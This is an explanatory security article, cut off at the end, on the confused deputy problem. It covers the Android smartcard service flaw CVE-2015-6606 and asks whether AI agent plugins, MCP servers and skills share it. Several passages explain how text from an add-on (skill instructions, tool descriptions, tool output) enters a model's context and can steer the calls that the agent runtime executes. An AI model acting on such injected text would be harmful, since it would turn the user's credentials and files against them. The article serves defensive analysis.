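# The confused deputy problem in privileged services that load third-party add-ons, and whether AI agent plugins share the flaw

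## Background: hosts, add-ons and permissions

The confused deputy problem is a security flaw in which a party with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to use them on its behalf. Security researchers often raise it when discussing software that outsiders can extend, such as browsers with extensions or AI agents with plugins. An *add-on* is a third-party extension, and its *host* is the program that loads or starts it. A host is *privileged* if it holds permissions that nobody gave to the add-on's author.

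Until 2015, a number of Android phones shipped with a background service that let apps communicate with smartcard chips such as the SIM, and that loaded driver modules from third-party apps. On Google's Nexus 6, the service could change the state of the phone connection and change protected system settings. Roland (2016), in *Executing Arbitrary Code in the Context of the Smartcard System Service*, notes that Android does not normally let third-party apps do either. This raises the question of what a stranger's module may do once the service loads it.

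The same question comes up with an *agent*, meaning a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it chooses. Suppose an agent runs on a laptop, can open its user's files, and keeps the passwords to the user's email and to a company database. If the user installs a plugin written by a stranger, what may the plugin do? In both cases, the answer depends largely on which process the code runs in and which user account that process runs under.

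### Processes and users

A *process* is a running program together with the memory that the operating system has set aside for it. The operating system ordinarily prevents one process from reading or changing another's memory, but it does not separate pieces of code within the same process. When a host loads a module, the module's code goes into the host's memory and runs as part of the host. It can read whatever the host keeps in memory, such as a decrypted password. When the module asks to open a file, the operating system treats the request like any other from the host. It checks what the process may do, and has no record of which code inside the process made the request.

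A module has the same permissions as the service that loads it. Roland found, for example, that an app with no permissions of its own could supply code that ran with all the permissions of the smartcard service.

Java once gave code from different sources different rights within a single program. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), a description of the design by Google engineers, explains that Android deliberately does not do this. Developers can write Android apps in any language, compiled or interpreted, so the system cannot rely on a compiler to keep pieces of code apart. With very few exceptions, Android makes and enforces its security decisions at the process boundary.

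A process's permissions depend largely on the *user identity* it runs under. The idea comes from shared UNIX machines, where each person had an account with a numeric user ID and each file had an owner. A program carries the user ID of the person who started it and can open the files that person can open. This protects people on a shared machine from each other but does little to protect them from their own programs. Desktop computers have largely kept this arrangement, even though most have only one user. Some desktop systems now confine some programs more tightly, but programs still usually run as the user.

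A downloaded game can therefore read the user's tax returns. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that an attacker on such a system often has no security boundary to break. The system's rules allow ransomware to encrypt every file the user can write to, and they allow any program the user runs to copy the browser's login tokens.

This also means that a second process provides less protection on a desktop than one might expect. The two processes have separate memory, but if they run as the same user, they can open the same files, quite possibly including the file where the first one stores its passwords.

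### Android's permissions

Android reuses the old UNIX user ID mechanism but assigns an ID to each app instead of each person. It runs each app in its own process with its own private directory. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* page, the system stops an app that tries to dial the phone without permission or read another app's data. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits whatever language the app's developer used. A *sandbox* is an enforced limit on the files, network and system functions that a program can reach.

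An app's code therefore normally runs with that app's permissions, no matter what started it. *Google Android* (2009), an early review of the system's security, gives an example: when a game calls a map app, the map code still runs in the map app's process and under the map app's identity. The smartcard service differed because it loaded code from an app's package into itself. Android has one official exception to the normal arrangement. The compatibility rules in the Android Open Source Project's *UID and Process Isolation* require devices to let several apps share a user ID if their developers have properly signed them for it, and these apps may then also share a process.

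A *permission* is a named right that the system attaches to an app's user ID. It is a narrower thing than *authority*, which is everything a program is able to do, including what it can get done by asking other programs. Mayrhofer and colleagues sort Android's permissions into five classes of rising severity:

1. Android grants the mildest permissions automatically at installation, mainly so that there is a record of them.
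2. Runtime permissions guard commonly used personal data such as location. Since Android 6.0 the app has to ask the user for them while it is in use, where earlier versions settled the matter at installation.
3. Special access covers riskier powers such as installing other packages, and the user has to go into the settings and switch it on by hand.
4. Privileged permissions go only to pre-installed apps that the phone's manufacturer has listed.
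5. Signature permissions go only to software that bears the same signing key as the component that declared them. For the system's own permissions, that is the platform's key.

Users typically cannot grant permissions in the last two classes. The smartcard service's rights over phone state and secure settings were system permissions of this kind, so no prompt would have let a user grant them to an unknown developer's app.

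Apps still have to work together, but they cannot access each other's memory, so they send messages through the operating system. This is called *inter-process communication*, and Android's mechanism for it is Binder. When one program calls another, Binder gives the called program the caller's user ID, as *Android Security Framework* (2014) describes. For example, when an app asks the location service for a position, the service checks that the app's user ID holds the location permission before answering.

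The kernel delivers messages to a service, but for most permissions the service itself must check whether the caller has permission. A service that omits this check will carry out the request for any caller. A module inside the service's process can access the service's data without sending a message, and when it calls other programs, Binder reports the host's user ID.

### What a signature proves

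*Code signing* means attaching a cryptographic signature to a package. The developer computes the signature from the package with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST (2018), the US standards institute, a valid signature proves that nobody has modified the code and identifies who controlled it at the time of signing. It does not show whether the code is good, since a careless developer can also produce a valid signature.

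Every Android app must be signed, but *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) notes that developers can create the certificate themselves, with no outside body vouching for the name on it. Android trusts the key implicitly when the user first installs the app. After that, an update must come from the holder of the same key, or of a new key that the old one has authorised, and even the app store cannot alter the code before delivering it. The signature therefore shows that an update comes from the same source as the original app, but it does not necessarily establish who that source is.

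A signature grants extra rights only where the system checks it against a particular key, as it does for signature permissions. The smartcard service loaded modules without this check.

### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file by itself. The software around it, called the *agent runtime*, runs the agent, holds the credentials, and executes the actions that the model requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange between the model and the runtime as a loop.

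Suppose the user asks the agent to find an invoice and send it to an accountant. The runtime passes this request to the model along with a list of *tools*, which are functions the runtime can call for the model. The list gives each tool's name, description and argument format. The model returns a structured request to search the files for an invoice. The runtime performs the search under its own user identity, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model. The model then requests the email tool, and the runtime logs in with the stored password and sends the message. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools.

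Everything the model reads before it acts is its *context*. The user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results all sit there together.

The model chooses each action but has no permissions of its own. The runtime has the permissions and, in the simplest design, executes whatever the model requests, though many runtimes prompt the user to confirm some calls. The model receives each tool's description and results, but never its code.

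Add-ons for agents include plugins, MCP servers and skills. A *plugin* is a package that extends an agent runtime and may contain code, tools, skills or settings. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (2026), a shared standard under which servers declare what they support and any compatible agent can call them. These servers can run on the user's machine or elsewhere, and typical ones give access to files, databases or Slack. A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for a kind of task. Agent Skills, the home page of the format, explains that an agent starts with only each skill's name and description, reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and may then run the scripts.

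These add-ons have gained more direct access to the user's files. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the change in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, starting with the ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024. Those plugins ran entirely on their providers' servers, and the model could send them only the kinds of request on a reviewed list. The Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, let servers run on the user's machine with the user's access. Skills followed in October 2025 and put free-form instructions and runnable scripts in the same folder.

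### Three relations between an add-on and an agent

The add-on's code can run inside the host's process, as the smartcard module did. OpenClaw, an agent runtime that people connect to their chat apps, runs its native plugins this way, in the same process as its central program, the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* states that these plugins are not sandboxed and that a loaded plugin has the same standing as the core code.

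The code can also run in a separate process under the same user. An agent commonly starts a local MCP server this way, as a child process that it communicates with over a simple text channel. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that the agent and server may hold equivalent privileges and that the channel is not a sandbox, so anyone who wants the server to have fewer rights has to set up the isolation themselves. Scripts in skills often run with the user's rights too, but this depends on the runtime. Li and colleagues give the example of a skill that runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local rights under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has since added optional isolation.

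An add-on can also reach the agent as text in the model's context, without running any code. This text includes skill instructions, tool descriptions and tool output. The model reads it alongside the user's request and may produce a call for the runtime to execute. The operating system can't check the add-on's identity, because text has no process or user ID and the call comes from the runtime.

Li and colleagues compare this with databases, where programmers long ago learned to send commands separately from the values customers type in, so that the database cannot mistake a value for a command. Skills have no such separation, and the model processes the instructions from the skill's author and the data the skill reads while running in the same way, as plain language.

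A single package can combine more than one of these relations. A local MCP server runs as a separate process and also puts its tool descriptions into the context. A skill puts its instructions into the context, while its scripts run outside it. The model normally gets a script's output without its source, so it may act on a result from code it hasn't seen. A remote MCP server runs no code on the user's machine and sends text.

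## The Android smartcard service

Michael Roland, a researcher at the University of Applied Sciences Upper Austria, discovered the flaw in the smartcard service on 23 June 2015. It later received the identifier CVE-2015-6606 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Roland demonstrated on two phones that a third-party driver module gained the service's permissions. After analysing other phones' software, he concluded that several manufacturers had shipped the same flaw.

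The designers had a practical reason for letting outsiders supply code, and it had to do with the hardware.

### Secure elements and their drivers

A *secure element* is a tamper-resistant smartcard chip in a phone. It runs small programs called applets and can hold secrets, such as the keys of a payment card, that never reach the phone's main processor. *Open Mobile API* (Roland and Hölzl, 2016) describes three forms: a chip that some manufacturers solder into the phone, a SIM card (itself a smartcard), and a chip inside some micro SD cards. A secure element can act as a contactless card when the user holds the phone against a payment terminal. Apps on the phone can also send it commands directly.

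Commands to a SIM go through the phone's modem, while commands to a soldered-in chip usually go through the controller for NFC, the short-range radio used in contactless payments. Modem software is proprietary and differs between phones. When Roland and Hölzl replaced the firmware of a Samsung Galaxy S3 with CyanogenMod, an alternative version of Android, their apps could no longer reach the SIM. The open-source driver they had added was incompatible with Samsung's modem software, so they had to reverse-engineer Samsung's driver to write a new one.

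SIMalliance's *Open Mobile API Specification* (2016) defines a common interface that hides these differences from apps. An app opens a connection to an applet on a secure element and exchanges commands with it, and a driver passes the commands on in whatever way the chip requires. Under a separate access control standard, the secure element itself stores rules that identify apps by their signing certificates and state which applets each app may reach. A component called the access control enforcer sits between the apps and the drivers, reads these rules and checks each command against them.

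SIMalliance, a non-profit trade association, released the first version of the specification in February 2011. It made an interface for additional drivers mandatory so that phones could support new kinds of secure element that might appear. Users add and remove drivers while the phone is running by installing and removing app packages. According to Roland, version 2.05, from early 2014, already required this. The maker of a new type of secure SD card, for example, could publish a driver as an app, and its customers would not have to wait for the phone's manufacturer to update the firmware.

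SIMalliance left the details of the driver interface to whoever implemented it, but it set three requirements:

- Only the API's own transport layer may use the drivers, so that apps cannot go around the access checks.
- A reference implementation must be available.
- A driver loaded at runtime must not replace an existing one.

The first and third of these protect the secure elements and the built-in drivers, but none limits what a driver may do to the service that loads it.

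Giesecke & Devrient, a German smartcard company, wrote an open-source implementation for Android called the Secure Element Evaluation Kit (SEEK). Google had not merged it into Android's public source code when Roland wrote his report, but many phone manufacturers had adopted it on their own. Roland found the same architecture, and much of the same code, in every implementation he examined. He assumes the manufacturers all started from SEEK version 3.1.0 or earlier.

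The Open Mobile API was widespread by then. GlobalPlatform's *Industry Bodies Collaborate to Expand Secure Element Access for Secure Mobile Services* (2016) reports it on more than 250 models of Android phone. That figure includes every model with the interface, however the manufacturer built it, so we cannot tell from it how many had the flaw.

### How the service loaded a driver

The smartcard service had built-in drivers, typically one for the SIM and sometimes one for a soldered-in chip. It could also load more drivers from other apps.

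The service found these drivers by searching the installed apps for package names that began with one of a few fixed prefixes. Developers choose their own package names, so a matching name did not show who had written the app. The service ran this search when the phone started, and usually again whenever an app requested a list of the available secure elements. The procedure did not require the user to open the app that contained the driver.

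Within each matching app, the service looked for suitably named *classes*, the units that make up a Java program, and loaded each one into the service's own process. Roland's simplified version of the code shows that the service had to request the other app's code from Android, and that it did so with an option set to ignore security restrictions. Whoever wrote this evidently knew that Android normally keeps apps separate and chose to override that.

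The service then created an object from the class. In Java, this automatically runs a part of the class called the constructor. The simplified code looks up the functions a driver needs, such as one to pass on a command, only after this step. The outsider's code had therefore already run before the service could tell whether it had loaded a working driver.

The service also gave the constructor a reference to its own main object. Roland calls this a leak that made it much easier for the module to interact with the Android system. He adds that a module might have been able to change the service's internal state.

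The service never checked where the module came from. It could have accepted only modules signed with a particular key, or only those from apps with a permission that Android withholds from ordinary developers. An app needed no permission to supply code that the service would run as its own, although it normally needed one to send the service requests.

Modules had the service's permissions because they ran in its process. They would have had those permissions even without the reference to the service's main object, which only made the service more convenient to abuse. Because the checks were missing, any developer who could get an app onto the phone could supply a module.

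A malicious developer could also have combined the permissions available to the module with those of the app that contained it. The app still had its own process, which could exchange messages with the module, and it could request permissions such as internet access. Roland points out that a developer might have used this to connect a secure element to the internet, though he did not build such a connection for his report.

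### What the tests showed

Roland wrote a test app whose driver collected information about the process it was running in and tried a few protected functions. The driver then sent the results to an ordinary screen in the same app.

On an Oppo N5117 phone running Android 4.3, the driver ran in process 3030 under user ID 1032, which belonged to the smartcard service. The screen that displayed the results ran in process 4088 under the app's own user ID, 10102. Both came from the same package, but Android treated them as two different users. The same separation occurred on a Nexus 6 running Android 5.1.

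The driver had four permissions on each phone:

| Permission | Available to ordinary apps | Oppo N5117 | Nexus 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use NFC | Yes | Gained | Gained |
| Receive notice that the phone has started | Yes | Gained | Gained |
| Read external storage | Yes | Gained | Not gained |
| Write secure settings | No | Gained | Gained |
| Modify phone state | No | Not gained | Gained |

Three of the five are of limited interest, because an ordinary app can get them by requesting them. The other two are system permissions.

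The permission to write secure settings was not enough for the driver to change them. Android refused the attempt on both phones because the settings component also required a second permission, which the service did not have. Other parts of Android also relied on the first permission. Turning NFC on or off requires it, and Roland used this to confirm on the Oppo that his driver had it.

The permission to modify the phone state was more serious. On the Nexus 6, Roland logged a successful call by the driver to a function that this permission protects, whereas the Oppo blocked the call. He then listed other functions that require the permission according to Android's source code, including answering an incoming call silently, switching the mobile radio on and off, enabling mobile data and changing the modem's parameters. He does not report trying each of these functions.

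The same loading code therefore exposed more on one phone than on the other. The damage a malicious module could do depended on the permissions the manufacturer had given the service, which were unrelated to what a driver needed.

On both phones, the driver could also list the secure elements without holding the permission that an app normally needs. It found the SIM and the fake secure element that the test app itself provided. When it tried to reach the applications on the SIM, the access control enforcer stopped it, because the test SIM contained no access rules and the enforcer treated this as a refusal. Even on a SIM with rules, the driver would have gained access only if one of them covered the smartcard service's own certificate.

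This offered some protection, but it probably wasn't robust. The enforcer was part of the same service that loaded the module, so no process boundary separated the two. Roland hypothesized that a module might bypass the enforcer by altering the service's internal state or by accessing the secure element directly, but he said this needed further research. He had somewhat better grounds on the Nexus 6, where the permission to modify the phone state also covers functions that send commands straight to the SIM. He assumed that a module could use these functions to reach any application or file on the card, but his report does not describe a successful attempt.

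### Which phones had the flaw

Roland's table of devices has fifteen entries covering fourteen models, since the Nexus 6 appears with both Android 5.1 and Android 6.0. Eight entries are vulnerable and seven are not.

The vulnerable devices are two HTC phones, two Huawei phones, the Motorola RAZR i, the Nexus 6 running Android 5.1, the Oppo N5117 and the Samsung Galaxy S3. The unaffected devices are five later Samsung models, the Sony Xperia Z3 Compact and the Nexus 6 running Android 6.0.

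Roland reports running his test app on only two of these phones. Because every implementation seemed to descend from SEEK, he concluded that every phone that loaded add-on drivers was affected, and he listed the other six entries as vulnerable on that basis. In the table, the vulnerable entries are exactly the ones that support add-on drivers. The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a test.

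The table is also little help in judging how common the flaw was, because it contains only phones that Roland could get hold of and on which he found the Open Mobile API. The Android version alone does not show whether a phone had the flaw. An HTC One (M8) with Android 5.0.2 was vulnerable, while a Samsung Galaxy S4 mini with the older Android 4.4.2 was not.

Google rated the flaw "High" in its October 2015 security bulletin (Android Open Source Project, 2015), one step below "Critical", which it gives to flaws an attacker can exploit remotely, for instance through a web page. To exploit this one, an attacker first had to get a malicious module onto the phone inside an app. Google also said it had received no reports of anyone exploiting the newly reported issues against users.

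*CVE-2015-6606* (2015), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. This seems too high given Roland's tests. The module gained four permissions on each phone, only one or two of them unavailable to ordinary apps, and it did not gain control of the whole device.

### Disclosure and the manufacturers' responses

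Roland kept the details private for seven months so that the companies involved could fix the flaw. He reported it to Google on 30 June 2015, a week after the discovery. The Nexus 6 was part of Google's own product line, and he assumed that Google was best placed to inform the other Android manufacturers. He also reported it to the chip company NXP, because some phones contained a similar service with an NXP package name and the same weakness. He reported it to Giesecke & Devrient on 1 July.

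The rest of the timeline in Roland's report runs as follows:

- **24 July 2015:** Giesecke & Devrient released SEEK 4.0.0, which did not have the flaw.
- **20 August:** Google notified Giesecke & Devrient of the flaw, seven weeks after Roland had done so himself.
- **25 August:** Google told Roland that it would inform its partners in early September and that Android 6.0 would fix the Nexus 6.
- **5 October:** Google published its bulletin and released Android 6.0.
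- **25 January 2016:** Roland published his full report and example code.

Giesecke & Devrient could respond within a month because it was already rewriting the service when it received Roland's report. SEEK 4.0.0 still accepts drivers from other developers but runs them outside the smartcard service's process. Phones already on sale did not get the fix automatically. The Android Open Source Project bulletin links to the SEEK website for the fix, whereas for most other flaws it links to Android's own source code. Manufacturers with their own copies of SEEK presumably had to make the change themselves.

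It is not entirely clear when Google fixed the Nexus 6. According to the bulletin, Android builds from LMY48T onwards address the month's issues, and LMY48T is also the first safe build in the INCIBE entry's description. But Roland repeated his tests on the Nexus 6 with LMY48Y, a later build judging by its letter, and got similar results. If so, the phone probably remained vulnerable until its owner installed Android 6.0.

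Android 6.0 ended the problem on the Nexus 6 because Google had removed the smartcard service. Roland puts the word "fixed" in quotation marks, and he could not establish whether Google removed the service because of the flaw. Another possible reason is Google's acquisition of Softcard, a US mobile payment service. Martijn Coenen, a Google engineer, explained on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow that the Nexus 6 had supported SIM-based payments for Softcard and that Google removed the code after the acquisition. Google's message of 25 August fits either explanation, because Google could truthfully promise that the next release would fix the flaw even if it already planned to drop the service.

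The software on the unaffected Samsung and Sony phones had the Open Mobile API but did not load add-on drivers. Roland did not know whether the two companies had noticed the security problem or had just not wanted outside drivers on their phones.

### Removing the loading feature

Roland says the easiest remedy was to stop loading outside drivers. A manufacturer could do this by deleting the calls to two functions, one that loaded the drivers at start-up and one that refreshed them later. Roland published patches that did this for SEEK 3.0.0 and 3.1.0. From his analysis, Samsung and Sony seemed to have done the same on their unaffected phones.

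Removing support for add-on drivers completely fixes this particular flaw. No outside code enters the process, so no outsider gets its permissions, and there is no check for someone to bypass later. The built-in drivers still work, so apps can still use the SIM. Roland also considered checking each driver's signature and moving drivers into separate processes. Both options keep add-on support but need more care to get right.

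Without runtime loading, only the phone's manufacturer can add a driver, by updating the firmware. The maker of a new kind of secure element therefore depends on each manufacturer to support it, and older phones may never get a driver. Roland notes that SIMalliance required support for loading drivers at runtime, so a phone without this feature did not meet the specification at the time.

The loss was probably small for most users. The Xperia Z3 Compact had built-in drivers for the three most common forms of secure element: the SIM, a soldered-in chip and secure SD cards. The Galaxy S6 had drivers for the first two. Extra drivers mattered mainly for hardware that did not yet exist. People choose many agent runtimes largely for their add-ons, so refusing to load add-ons there would be a far greater loss.

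The specification later became less strict on this point. GlobalPlatform, the industry body that wrote the access control standard, took over the Open Mobile API from SIMalliance in November 2016. GlobalPlatform's *Open Mobile API Specification* (2018) still makes a driver interface mandatory, but says only that the interface may support installing drivers at runtime. A phone with only built-in drivers could arguably comply with that version. The advice to implementers still covers bypassed access checks and replaced built-in drivers, but not how to protect the host from a driver that it loads.

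Google went further and removed the entire service, which took away more functionality. According to Roland's table, the Nexus 6 with Android 6.0 had no drivers of any kind, so apps that had used the Open Mobile API to reach the SIM could no longer do so. The interface eventually returned to Android. The Android Open Source Project's *OMAPI Vendor Stable Interface* describes it as a standard way to communicate with a phone's secure element. Apps can use it, and since Android 13 so can the manufacturers' own hardware modules.

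## What a confused deputy is, and whether loading an add-on makes one

Roland calls the smartcard flaw a code injection vulnerability. One might also call it a confused deputy, because a service with high permissions acted for an app that had none. The name affects the choice of remedy, and the well-known remedy for confused deputies would have done little about a module already running inside the service.

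### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story "nearly true", since he changed some inessential details. It goes as follows:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run it and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
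2. Staff changed the compiler so that it also collected statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a right called the "home files license". A program with this license could write to files in its own directory.
4. SYSX also contained a file called BILL, which held the billing information.
5. A user learned the name of this file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
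6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler had permission for everything it did. According to *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), the fault was that the compiler used its right to write to BILL for an unintended purpose.

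Their version of the story is slightly simpler than Hardy's. They give the compiler access to BILL so that it can record charges, whereas Hardy's compiler had no reason to use BILL and could write there only because its license covered the whole directory. A license for STAT alone would have protected the billing information, but the user could still have named STAT and ruined the statistics. Hardy notes that any solution has to protect STAT too.

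### Why checking file names did not help

Hardy went through the checks that the compiler might have made on the user's file name:

- It could have refused files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output to another directory.
- It could have refused files in SYSX. However, the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote this code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want the output there.
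- It could have refused the name BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

The debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when staff gave the compiler its license to support an unrelated feature. To notice the problem, they would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file. Even then, Hardy says, it is not clear what they should have done.

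Tymshare also had trouble with the operating system's rules for opening files. Each new clause that allowed access in some situation created security problems in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

None of the checks on names show whether *this user* may write to the file. The compiler had authority both from its license and from the user who ran it. It was supposed to use the license to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging output. But its request to the operating system contained only a file name, so it couldn't specify which authority to use.

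Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. This fixed the original case, because the compiler could ask to open BILL under the user's authority and the request would properly fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system used other mechanisms to control access to things other than files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the new call.

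### Passing a capability with the request

Hardy's preferred solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder had already defined the term similarly in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

In a capability system, the staff who install the compiler give it a capability for STAT, which it uses whenever it writes statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses that one to write the debugging output. The compiler never handles a file name, and the operating system does not have to work out whose rights apply.

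The attack then fails at the start, because a user without the right to write to BILL or STAT has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler. A user who does have the right to write in SYSX can still send output there, which a check on names would have prevented.

When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a *file descriptor*, a number that refers to the open file, and it can pass the descriptor to another process. The recipient can use the file without knowing its name or having the right to open it. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. They do not count the "POSIX capabilities" in some Unix systems, which are a fixed set of broad powers, such as the power to change the owner of any file.

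Hardy had a stake in the answer because he was senior architect at Key Logic and helped build KeyKOS, an operating system based entirely on capabilities. He reports that his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent conventional ones and performed very well. He gives no measurements, so this is a designer's opinion of his own work. His account of what went wrong at Tymshare does not depend on that opinion.

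### Ambient authority

Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that has to manage authority from several sources. It becomes a confused deputy when someone manipulates it into using that authority inappropriately.

*Ambient authority* is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. It is like a door that has no key and opens by itself if it recognises the person in front of it. Unix file permissions work this way, since a program presents no credentials when it asks to open a file.

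A deputy needs a way to distinguish its authorities. If the compiler had one key for its own files and received another from the user, it could use each for its intended purpose. It cannot do this when all its authority is ambient, however careful its programmers are.

Removing ambient authority makes safe deputies possible but does not guarantee them. A program that holds separate keys could still try each one on a file until one works, and so overwrite BILL for an unauthorized caller. To avoid this, the program has to remember what each key is for, which requires knowing why it received the key.

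Miller and colleagues therefore recommend a stronger property, which they call "no designation without authority", meaning that naming a resource always conveys the right to use it. A deputy then receives the matching authority with each request, so the purpose of that authority is clear. Systems based on access control lists cannot have this property. Each list is attached to a resource and records who may use it, so a program needs a separate way to name the resource, and that name can come from someone who isn't on the list.

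### What capabilities do not prevent

Miller and colleagues say that under this property a malicious party cannot get a deputy to act on a forbidden resource by naming it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) confirms this in a formal model and then shows that an attacker can misuse a deputy in other ways.

The model is a small programming language in which every memory location *r* has an owner, O(*r*). Code that runs for a party P may write to *r* only if P ranks at least as high as O(*r*). The attacker can insert any code at one point in the program. The inserted code runs with the attacker's low rank, and trusted code runs before or after it. The attacker is interested in some set of locations.

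A program is free from confused deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker inserts, at least one of these conditions holds for each location of interest when the program finishes:

- **No adversary control:** the location would have ended up with the same value if the attacker had inserted different code.
- **Direct adversary write:** the attacker could have written that final value to the location without help.

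The second condition exists because an attacker who can write to a location directly doesn't need a deputy. In Hardy's story, both conditions fail for BILL, because its final contents depended on what the user gave the compiler, and the user could not have written to it directly.

Capabilities prevent this attack because the attacker cannot obtain the reference to pass on. Rajani and colleagues call the attack *explicit designation*. They contrast it with *implicit designation*, where the deputy already holds the capability for the protected location and the attacker influences what it writes there. They give three examples:

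- The trusted code copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot. Rajani and colleagues liken this to SQL injection, in which a web server passes an attacker's text to a database that the attacker cannot reach.
- The trusted code writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker has set.
- The memory contains a reference to a protected location from the start. The trusted code follows the reference and writes a value there that the attacker has chosen.

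In all these cases the deputy is using a capability it is supposed to have, so no capability check will stop it. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack if the trusted code and initial memory contain no references to protected locations that interest the attacker. They admit that a language with this restriction would be useless for almost all practical purposes, since a deputy usually exists to use something others are not allowed to use.

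They also describe an alternative called provenance tracking. The system labels each value according to the least trusted party that may have influenced it, and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. The full version also tracks the influence a value has when it determines which branch of a program runs.

Rajani and colleagues compare these mechanisms on ten small programs, five of which contain an attack. Ordinary access control stops none of the five attacks, capabilities reliably stop the two with explicit designation, and full tracking stops all five. But full tracking also halts two of the five harmless programs and slows every program.

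The definition also needs exceptions. For example, the size of a user's source file legitimately affects the bill for compiling it, so a strict rule would prevent the compiler from ever charging anyone. Rajani and colleagues let programmers mark such code as *endorsed*, meaning that the deputy knowingly acts on the other party's input, and exclude it from the definition.

Rajani and colleagues disagree with Miller and colleagues less than it may seem. Miller and colleagues limit their strongest claim to attackers who name a forbidden resource, and they say that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. Rajani and colleagues in effect show how much falls outside that claim. But their own definition covers only writing, so it would miss a deputy that an attacker leads to reveal a secret.

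### The case for calling the smartcard service a confused deputy

The argument has three premises.

1. **The service had authority of its own.** On the Nexus 6, this included the permission to modify the phone state, which Android does not give to ordinary apps.
2. **A less privileged party chose what the service acted on.** The service never checked where a driver came from, so an app's developer decided what code it would load.
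3. **The service used its authority for that party.** An app cannot put code into another app's process. The service could put code into its own process, and it did this for the app.

The first two are clearly true. The third is true only if the ability to run code as the service counts as one of the service's authorities. It seems to, since authority means everything a program is able to do. This ability is arguably the service's most valuable authority, because all the service's permissions come with it.

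The formal definition gives the same result if we treat the code in the service's process as the protected location. That code depended on what the app's developer supplied, and the app could not have written it into the process itself. Both conditions fail, as they did for BILL.

In Hardy's story, the user at Tymshare named a file that belonged to someone else, whereas the app's developer offered the service their own code, which they had every right to share. Hardy's remedy would not have helped even at the loading step, because a capability for that code would have been valid and the service would still have loaded the module. In the terms Rajani and colleagues use, this is closer to the web server that passes on an attacker's text than to the compiler, because the service already had access to the protected place and the outsider determined what went into it.

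Another possible reply, that the service was not confused at all, is only partly convincing. SIMalliance required support for drivers loaded at runtime, so the designers did mean the service to run outside code, and Rajani and colleagues would not count an endorsed action as an attack. But the designers presumably wanted drivers to pass commands to new kinds of secure element. Loading the drivers into the service's process also let them switch the mobile radio on and off, and it is hard to believe that the designers wanted that.

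### The objection: the module already has the authority

Suppose the loaded module calls a function that changes the phone state. Android's telephony component checks the caller's permissions, finds the smartcard service's user ID, and allows the call.

No component here clearly acted as a deputy. The telephony component did its check correctly, and the smartcard service received no request and made no decision. The module was running with the service's permissions and used them without having to trick another component. This is *inherited authority*, which add-on code has because it runs inside the host or under the host's user account.

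The remedies for confused deputies confirm this. The switch-hats call would not have restrained the module, which could have chosen any hat. Replacing the service's permissions with capabilities in its memory would not have helped much either. Android does not separate pieces of code within a process, so the module could have found and used those capabilities.

Some capability systems do separate code within a process. In what Miller and colleagues call an object-capability system, code can use only the objects it has been given references to, and it cannot search memory for others. In such a system, handing the module a reference to the service's main object would have been a serious mistake in itself, because the module would have gained whatever that object allowed. On Android, which does not separate code within a process this way, the reference was mostly a convenience.

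Hardy also briefly distinguishes the two problems. He notes that users yield their authority to the compiler when they run it, and that Trojan horses exploit this. A Trojan horse is a program that does harm with the rights of whoever runs it, and Hardy calls it the "companion problem" of the confused deputy. Its user is honest and the program causes the harm, whereas in the compiler story the user causes harm through an honest program. If we treat the smartcard service as the user, a malicious driver is a Trojan horse.

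### Borrowed programs and weakness classes

Researchers were studying this companion problem well before Hardy named the confused deputy. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the problem of confining a program. Saltzer and Schroeder define *confinement* as letting a "borrowed program" access data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. The borrowed program needs no deputy because its user has given it the data to work on.

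This fits the driver module fairly well, since the service borrowed it from another developer. But it is incomplete, because confinement in this sense is about leaks, and the module could also change things without releasing any information, for example by switching off the mobile radio.

Saltzer and Schroeder also describe a *protected subsystem*, a set of programs and data enclosed in its own domain. A domain is the set of objects a party can currently access directly. Only the subsystem's programs can reach its data, and everyone else has to call the subsystem at designated entry points. In these terms, a confused deputy is a subsystem that serves a bad request at an entry point. The smartcard service instead loaded the outsider's code into its own domain, where the entry points offered no protection against it.

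The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software security flaws maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, has two relevant classes.

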